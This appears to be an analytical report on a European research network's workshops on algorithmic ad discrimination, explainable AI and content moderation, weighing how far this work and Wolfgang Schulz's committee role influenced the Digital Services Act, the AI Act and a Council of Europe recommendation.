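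Price can't be the whole explanation, because platforms also predict how relevant each ad will be to each user, and an ad with a high relevance score can win against a higher bid. In a 2019 study, researchers from Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the technology group Upturn placed several job ads on Facebook with the same targeting options. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, while the audience for lumber jobs was 90% male. (The clinic's report gives 72% for the lumber jobs, but that was the share of viewers who were white.) If the only factor were that women cost more to reach, both ads should have leaned towards men. The difference suggests that Facebook's system also used each ad's content to predict who would click, and so repeated the existing division of jobs between men and women.

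The third stage makes the other two hard to challenge. A woman who never sees the programming ad doesn't know it exists, and in a discrimination case she would usually have to prove that the platform had withheld it from her. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a view more favourable to users, finding that Meta had failed to show that its advertising algorithm did not discriminate and that the company should have monitored and adjusted it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

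The fellows proposed remedies for each stage. For targeting, they wanted platforms to make lawful settings the default and to warn advertisers when a campaign might be producing discriminatory results. For delivery, they wanted users to control their own advertising profiles. For display, they designed an avatar, a game-like figure that would show users the data the platform had collected about them and the attributes an advertiser had used to target them with a job ad.

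The warning to advertisers looks the most promising of these. In the invented example, the employer would learn from it that only 36% of viewers were women. A user who corrected her profile to show an interest in programming might get a better relevance score, but the cosmetics companies would still outbid the employer for her attention. The avatar would explain the result but not change it.

Even a well-informed employer might struggle to correct the imbalance by bidding more to show ads to women, because platforms such as Facebook and Google restrict sensitive targeting options in job ads to prevent discrimination. The platform itself would probably have to make the adjustment.

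### Schools in Helsinki and the duty to explain

The Berkman Klein Center's July 2021 clinic worked with a real client, Helsinki's education division, which planned to use AI in its vocational schools to support learning and student wellbeing and to keep students from dropping out. Together with the city and Saidot, an AI transparency company, the center asked twelve early-career researchers how people should oversee such a system and who should have a say in it.

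One group drew up a model of human oversight that connected the city's technical staff, the people who run the service and those who govern it. It also matched European legal and ethical requirements to the people they affected, and sketched a website where the public could follow what the AI tools were doing. The other group adapted a method from Catalonia into a four-phase guide for involving students, staff and residents from design to use. Franziska Poszler, one of the fellows, pointed out that such participation can slow a project, but that it matters more in schools because students can't opt out of public education. According to the final report, this work improved school management in "a European capital", but the report gives no details.

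HIIG's clinic on explainable AI, in September 2021, was closer to Schulz's own field. Twelve people met for four days near Bad Belzig, outside Berlin, to discuss what an organisation must tell people when a computer has made a decision about them. The clinic was less international than the other formats because all twelve worked in Germany, and eight of them, including Schulz, were at HIIG or HBI.

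The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the "logic" of certain automated decisions. The participants took "logic" to mean the structure and sequence of the data processing, but not necessarily every technical detail. They judged an explanation by whether it allows a person to appeal. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan. Neither the code nor a bare credit score would help her. But if the bank tells her that two missed payments in 2019 weighed most heavily, she can check whether she missed them.

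But the bank may not know the actual reason. Developers often explain a complex model with a second, simpler model that only approximates it, so the woman might dispute a reason in her appeal that the first model never used. The participants therefore put more emphasis on documenting the input data and the system's design from the beginning. They also argued that a technically accurate explanation can still be hard to understand, so developers should evaluate both accuracy and clarity.

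The other formats had less to do with AI:

- The Berkman Klein Center's sprint in late 2020 brought together about forty students, who wrote a guide to digital education during the pandemic.
- The Digital Asia Hub's sprint on digital self-determination, in spring 2021, produced a Wikipedia article and an open syllabus.
- The University of Johannesburg's sprint, in June and July 2021, gathered 25 fellows to discuss what digital sovereignty could mean for Africa and led to a collection of studies.
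- The Digital Asia Hub's clinic on cities, in October 2021, produced a plan for an ethical Bangkok and a card game about the future of South Tarawa in Kiribati.
- At HIIG's discussion that month, about thirty participants considered ideas such as a mandatory ethical assessment for digital products.

### Advice without tests

In its press release for the closing event, *Lösungen für eine ethische Digitalisierung* (2022), HIIG said the network had demonstrated how to manage digital change by ethical standards. This goes too far, because the outputs in the final report are mostly policy papers, guides, syllabuses and designs, and none is a test of whether a proposal works. In the same release, Schulz argued more modestly that getting from principles to practices takes special formats in which people can work across disciplines and cultures.

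Short formats can't do much more than this. HIIG asked fellows in the job advertising clinic for 10 to 20 hours a week, or 20 to 40 hours in all. That was enough time to read the existing experiments and think of remedies, but not to run a new experiment. With a few more months and an advertising budget, the fellows could have tested their warning to advertisers by recruiting employers to run similar job ads, telling half of them how many women had seen the first round, and comparing the audiences for the second.

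The moderation proposals would have been harder to test. To estimate how often software removes lawful posts, researchers would have needed trained people to judge a random sample of deleted posts, and in 2020 only the platforms had those posts.

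## Has this work influenced European policy on AI and platforms?

Taking part in a policy debate is the weakest form of influence, since anyone invited to a conference can do it. Influence is stronger when an official body asks a researcher for advice, and stronger still when that body cites the research in its own documents. The strongest form is a change to an official text that would not have happened without the researcher's work.

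Schulz, HIIG and the NoC have mostly contributed to European policy debate, through the three policy briefs on content moderation, a webinar on AI regulation and an article on the drafts of the EU's platform laws. Schulz has also advised the Bundestag and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg. The clearest citation of their work is an entry on a Council of Europe reading list. The strongest evidence of influence on a policy text is a non-binding Council of Europe recommendation of 2018, which a committee under Schulz drafted. There is no known evidence that Schulz, HIIG or the NoC changed the wording of the EU's two main laws in the field, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 on online platforms and the AI Act of 2024.

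### The sprint's proposals and the Digital Services Act

The dates make it unlikely that the briefs shaped the Commission's proposal for the DSA. The fellows presented their work on 11 November 2020, at an online event announced in HIIG's *AI and Content Moderation*. The press release, HIIG's *International researchers call for accountability and transparency regarding algorithmic content moderation* (2020), followed on 3 December. The Commission proposed the law on 15 December, less than five weeks after the presentation. Its public consultation had closed on 8 September, while the sprint was still running, and Iramina and colleagues mentioned that the Commission was already discussing the law.

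Even so, many of the proposals have a counterpart in the final law:

| Proposal in the briefs | Nearest DSA article | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users if software alone removed their post (Iramina and colleagues) | 17 (reasons for decisions) | Hardly at all |
| Standardised public reports on automated moderation (Iramina and colleagues) | 15 and 42 (transparency reports) | The DSA requires accuracy and error rates, but no country-by-country count of what software deletes |
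| Human review of complaints, with a deadline (Cowls and colleagues) | 20 (complaints) | Qualified staff must supervise decisions, but there is no fixed deadline, and small firms are exempt |
| An ombudsperson with binding powers (Cowls and colleagues) | 21 (dispute settlement) | Certified bodies give non-binding decisions |
| A yearly assessment of effects on free expression (Cowls and colleagues) | 34 (risk assessment) | The DSA covers many other risks too |
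| Compulsory audits, paid for through an independent body (Bloch-Wehba and colleagues) | 37 (audits) | Platforms choose and pay their auditors |
| Researcher access to moderation tools and an archive of deleted posts (Iramina and colleagues) | 40 (data access) | Approved researchers can request data, but platforms need not keep an archive for them |

The law most resembles the briefs in its rules on notices and complaints. Suppose again that a woman posts a racist insult in order to condemn it, and the platform deletes the post. Under the DSA, the platform must tell her why and whether it used software. She has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't let software alone decide her complaint. If she loses, she can go to a certified dispute body, but that body can't force the platform to restore the post or pay her anything. She may still end up in court, which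 Cowls and colleagues wanted users to avoid.

The DSA adopts the principle of audits but not the safeguard that the fellows cared about most, auditors' full independence from the platforms. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must submit to a yearly audit, give the auditor access to the relevant data, and publish the report with confidential parts removed. An auditor can't work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, which Bloch-Wehba and colleagues wanted to prevent.

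The fellows and the Commission were working from the same earlier laws, which explains the similarities more simply than influence does. Cowls and colleagues say they took their reporting duty from Germany's Network Enforcement Act and their impact assessment from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The EU's 2019 copyright directive already required some platforms to have a complaints procedure. A group of lawyers asked in 2020 to improve content moderation would probably have proposed similar measures.

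In February 2021, fellows at HIIG's clinic on job advertising proposed showing users which attributes an advertiser had used to target them. The DSA contains a similar duty, but the Commission had included it in its proposal two months before the clinic met. If the clinic had met the previous autumn, the similarity would have looked like evidence of its influence.

The briefs could still have influenced the law after December 2020, because the Parliament and the member states negotiated over the text until April 2022. Some changes were in line with what the fellows wanted. The negotiators added stricter rules on auditors' independence and required very large platforms to report the accuracy of their software for each official EU language, which addresses a weakness that Cowls and colleagues had described. On dispute settlement, the law moved away from the fellows' position, because the negotiators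 dropped the Commission's proposal to make the decisions binding on platforms.

Crediting the briefs with any of this would require an amendment, a committee paper or a negotiator's account that mentions them. The project's leaders don't claim to have such evidence. In the preface to the final report, Schulz and his two co-signatories say they are proud of the project's "lasting impact", but the DSA isn't among their examples. Any credit would belong mainly to the fellows, since the NoC takes no formal positions on policy.

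In 2021, during the negotiations, Schulz also commented directly on the Commission's drafts of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act in a German law journal article with Matthias Kettemann and Martin Fertmann. Without evidence that a negotiator used the article, it counts as participation in the debate rather than influence on the law.

### Schulz at the Council of Europe

Schulz's best claim to influence is outside the EU, at the Council of Europe, a separate organisation whose 47 member states in 2018 included every EU country. The Council ran a committee of experts on internet intermediaries from January 2016 to December 2017, according to its *Committee of experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET)*. The members elected Schulz as chair at their first meeting, in March 2016.

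The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016) lists Schulz under the University of Hamburg and HBI and doesn't mention HIIG. Credit for the work therefore belongs to Schulz, and perhaps to HBI, but little of it to HIIG. The list of participants also includes one representative each from Google, Facebook and Twitter, all of whom sent apologies.

The committee had to write two texts, a draft recommendation on the roles and responsibilities of intermediaries and a study of algorithms and human rights. It appointed Kettemann, then a researcher in Frankfurt, as rapporteur for the recommendation and Ben Wagner of the European University Viadrina as rapporteur for the study. Other members offered to help in small working groups. The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2017) shows that Schulz was still chairing the committee at its last meeting, in September 2017, when the members worked on finalising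 both texts.

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the recommendation on 7 March 2018. New (2018), in *Council Of Europe Adopts Guidelines On Role Of Internet Intermediaries*, counted some 60 detailed obligations and suggestions for governments. One of the most important deals with informal pressure. *Council of Europe publishes guidlines for internet intermediaries*, a summary by LINX, a British association of network operators, says that public authorities should have a legal basis for any demand on an intermediary that interferes with human rights. A minister who wants a platform to remove a post, for example, should rely on a law rather than an informal phone call.

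The second text, announced in the Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights*, examined the human-rights concerns that arise as algorithms play a larger part in decisions. The members had planned to cover topics including content filtering, search engines, discrimination, surveillance and elections. This was in 2016, well before the EU began work on the AI Act.

It is difficult to say how much of this was due to Schulz. A chair can steer a discussion and settle disputes, but other people drafted the texts, and governments made the final decision. The Council of Europe had also commissioned both texts before the members elected him, so they would have existed without him, perhaps with different contents. The recommendation is not legally binding on governments.

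The NoC's research also reached the committee. The secretariat's reading list for the first meeting includes a study with the same title as the 2015 comparison by Gasser and Schulz. The study is listed under liability rules, alongside judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and a report by the campaign group Article 19. This is a modest citation by an official body, and Schulz's place on the committee may have helped.

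The recommendation's influence on EU law is doubtful. Every EU government belonged to the Council of Europe, and a legal officer from the European Commission was on the list for the first meeting, though she too sent apologies. The people who wrote the DSA could easily have known about the recommendation. To find out whether they used it, the first step would be to look for a citation in the Commission's preparatory papers.

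### The 2019 essay

In *Roles and Responsibilities of Information Intermediaries*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Schulz used the recommendation as the starting point for his own proposals on misinformation. He mainly criticized the Network Enforcement Act, which gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove "manifestly unlawful" content and generally seven days to remove other unlawful content, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures.

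He argues that such a law makes platforms remove too much. They must decide quickly, with only the information on the platform, and without hearing both sides as a court would. A statement that breaks the law in one post may be lawful as satire in another. Wrongful removal also tends to go unnoticed, because the public can't debate a post that it never sees.

Schulz would reserve very fast removal for severe cases, such as false allegations that could set a violent mob on a vulnerable group. Everything else should go through a procedure that gives moderators, including human ones, time to consider each item properly. Where the facts are in dispute, as they often are in defamation cases, the platform might have to hear from the parties or consult outside fact-checkers. States should assess the effect on human rights before they legislate, and choose the least intrusive means.

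The main objection, which Schulz concedes, is that nobody had shown that the law caused much wrongful removal. In the first half of 2018, Twitter reported 264,818 complaints under the law and YouTube 214,827, but Facebook reported only 886, mostly because it steered users towards complaints under its own rules. These figures don't show how many removals were mistakes. His case therefore rests on incentives and has the same gap as the 2015 comparison. He answered that platforms should open their data to outside researchers, which is sensible, but the claim was still untested.

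His alternative is also open to a practical objection. Schulz says that misinformation can spread within hours and that no court or private tribunal could settle so many disputes. YouTube received more than 160,000 complaints under the German law in the second half of 2018, or nearly 900 a day. Careful human review of all but the gravest cases would be slow, expensive or both, and a person defamed by a false post might reasonably prefer the 24-hour rule.

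EU law ended up closer to Schulz's position than to the German law on this point. The DSA has no general 24-hour deadline, and Germany repealed most of the Network Enforcement Act in 2024 to make way for it. But the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 already required platforms to act "expeditiously" without setting a deadline in hours, so the Commission could have reached this position by keeping the existing rule.

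### The AI Act

Schulz is known to have played only a small part in the debate before the AI Act. In May 2020 he spoke at a webinar on the Commission's White Paper on AI, the consultation document that preceded the law. HIIG lists the Commission's representation in Germany and an association of German AI companies as co-organisers. The webinar was well timed because the consultation was still open, but the consultation drew more than 1,200 responses. HIIG's list of his publications and talks includes no submission on the Act and no parliamentary hearing about it. The list could easily be incomplete, but nothing so far shows that he or HIIG affected the Act's text.

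Their more substantial work came after the law was finished. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. HIIG has a project on this subject called "Human in the loop?", and in 2025 Schulz and six co-authors published a conference paper on the factors that influence human involvement in consumer lending decisions. A bank clerk who approves every refusal the software suggests is formally involved in the decision but does not oversee it effectively.

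The paper came out a year too late to influence the Act's wording, but well before the duties for high-risk systems apply. The Act came into force in August 2024, and these duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Banks and regulators therefore still have about a year to decide what counts as effective oversight of a lending decision, and research on how clerks work with such software could help them.

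### The claim about Helsinki's schools

The boldest claim of practical impact is in the same preface to the project's final report. Schulz and his co-signatories wrote in early 2022 that the project's public-sector work had already improved the way one European capital, which must be Helsinki, used AI to manage its schools.

The same report's chapter on the clinic doesn't support the claim. It describes what the fellows produced for the city, but not whether the city adopted any of it, what effect it had, or whether students were better off. The report came out only about seven months after the July 2021 clinic, which is little time for a school system to change its procedures and notice a result.

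Helsinki was also an unusually well-prepared client. By 2020 it was already testing a public register of the algorithms it used, according to Bloch-Wehba and colleagues. If its schools did become more careful with AI, they might have done so anyway. A statement from the education division about which recommendation it followed would largely settle the matter. Even then, most of the credit would go to the Berkman Klein Center, which ran the clinic, and the result would be better local practice rather than a change in European policy.

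### Enforcing the Digital Services Act

HIIG has been most closely involved with the DSA since the DSA became law. Schulz's profile lists a research network that aims to improve the law's implementation, and a German legal commentary on the DSA and its sister law that he co-edited in 2023 (HIIG). Such commentaries explain a law article by article, and German judges consult them when the wording is unclear. A good commentary can therefore affect the outcome of cases without any change to the law. Counting how often courts cite it would measure this influence.

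HIIG, HBI and the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, invited researchers to meet in Berlin on 3 and 4 December 2026 to review the first years of enforcement. The invitation, HIIG's *Symposium*, argues that a series of fast-moving crises exposed the limits of a system designed for "slower timescales".

They have a point, because the DSA requires very large platforms to assess their risks once a year, and the audit comes later still. An auditor might not look at how a platform handled a false rumour from the last week of an election campaign until a year afterwards. The Commission has special powers for serious threats to public security or health, but its ordinary cases are slow. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

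This criticism also applies to the 2020 sprint. The fellows' main proposals included a yearly assessment and a formal audit, which are better suited to finding a lasting fault in a platform's software than to stopping harm that is over in a week.
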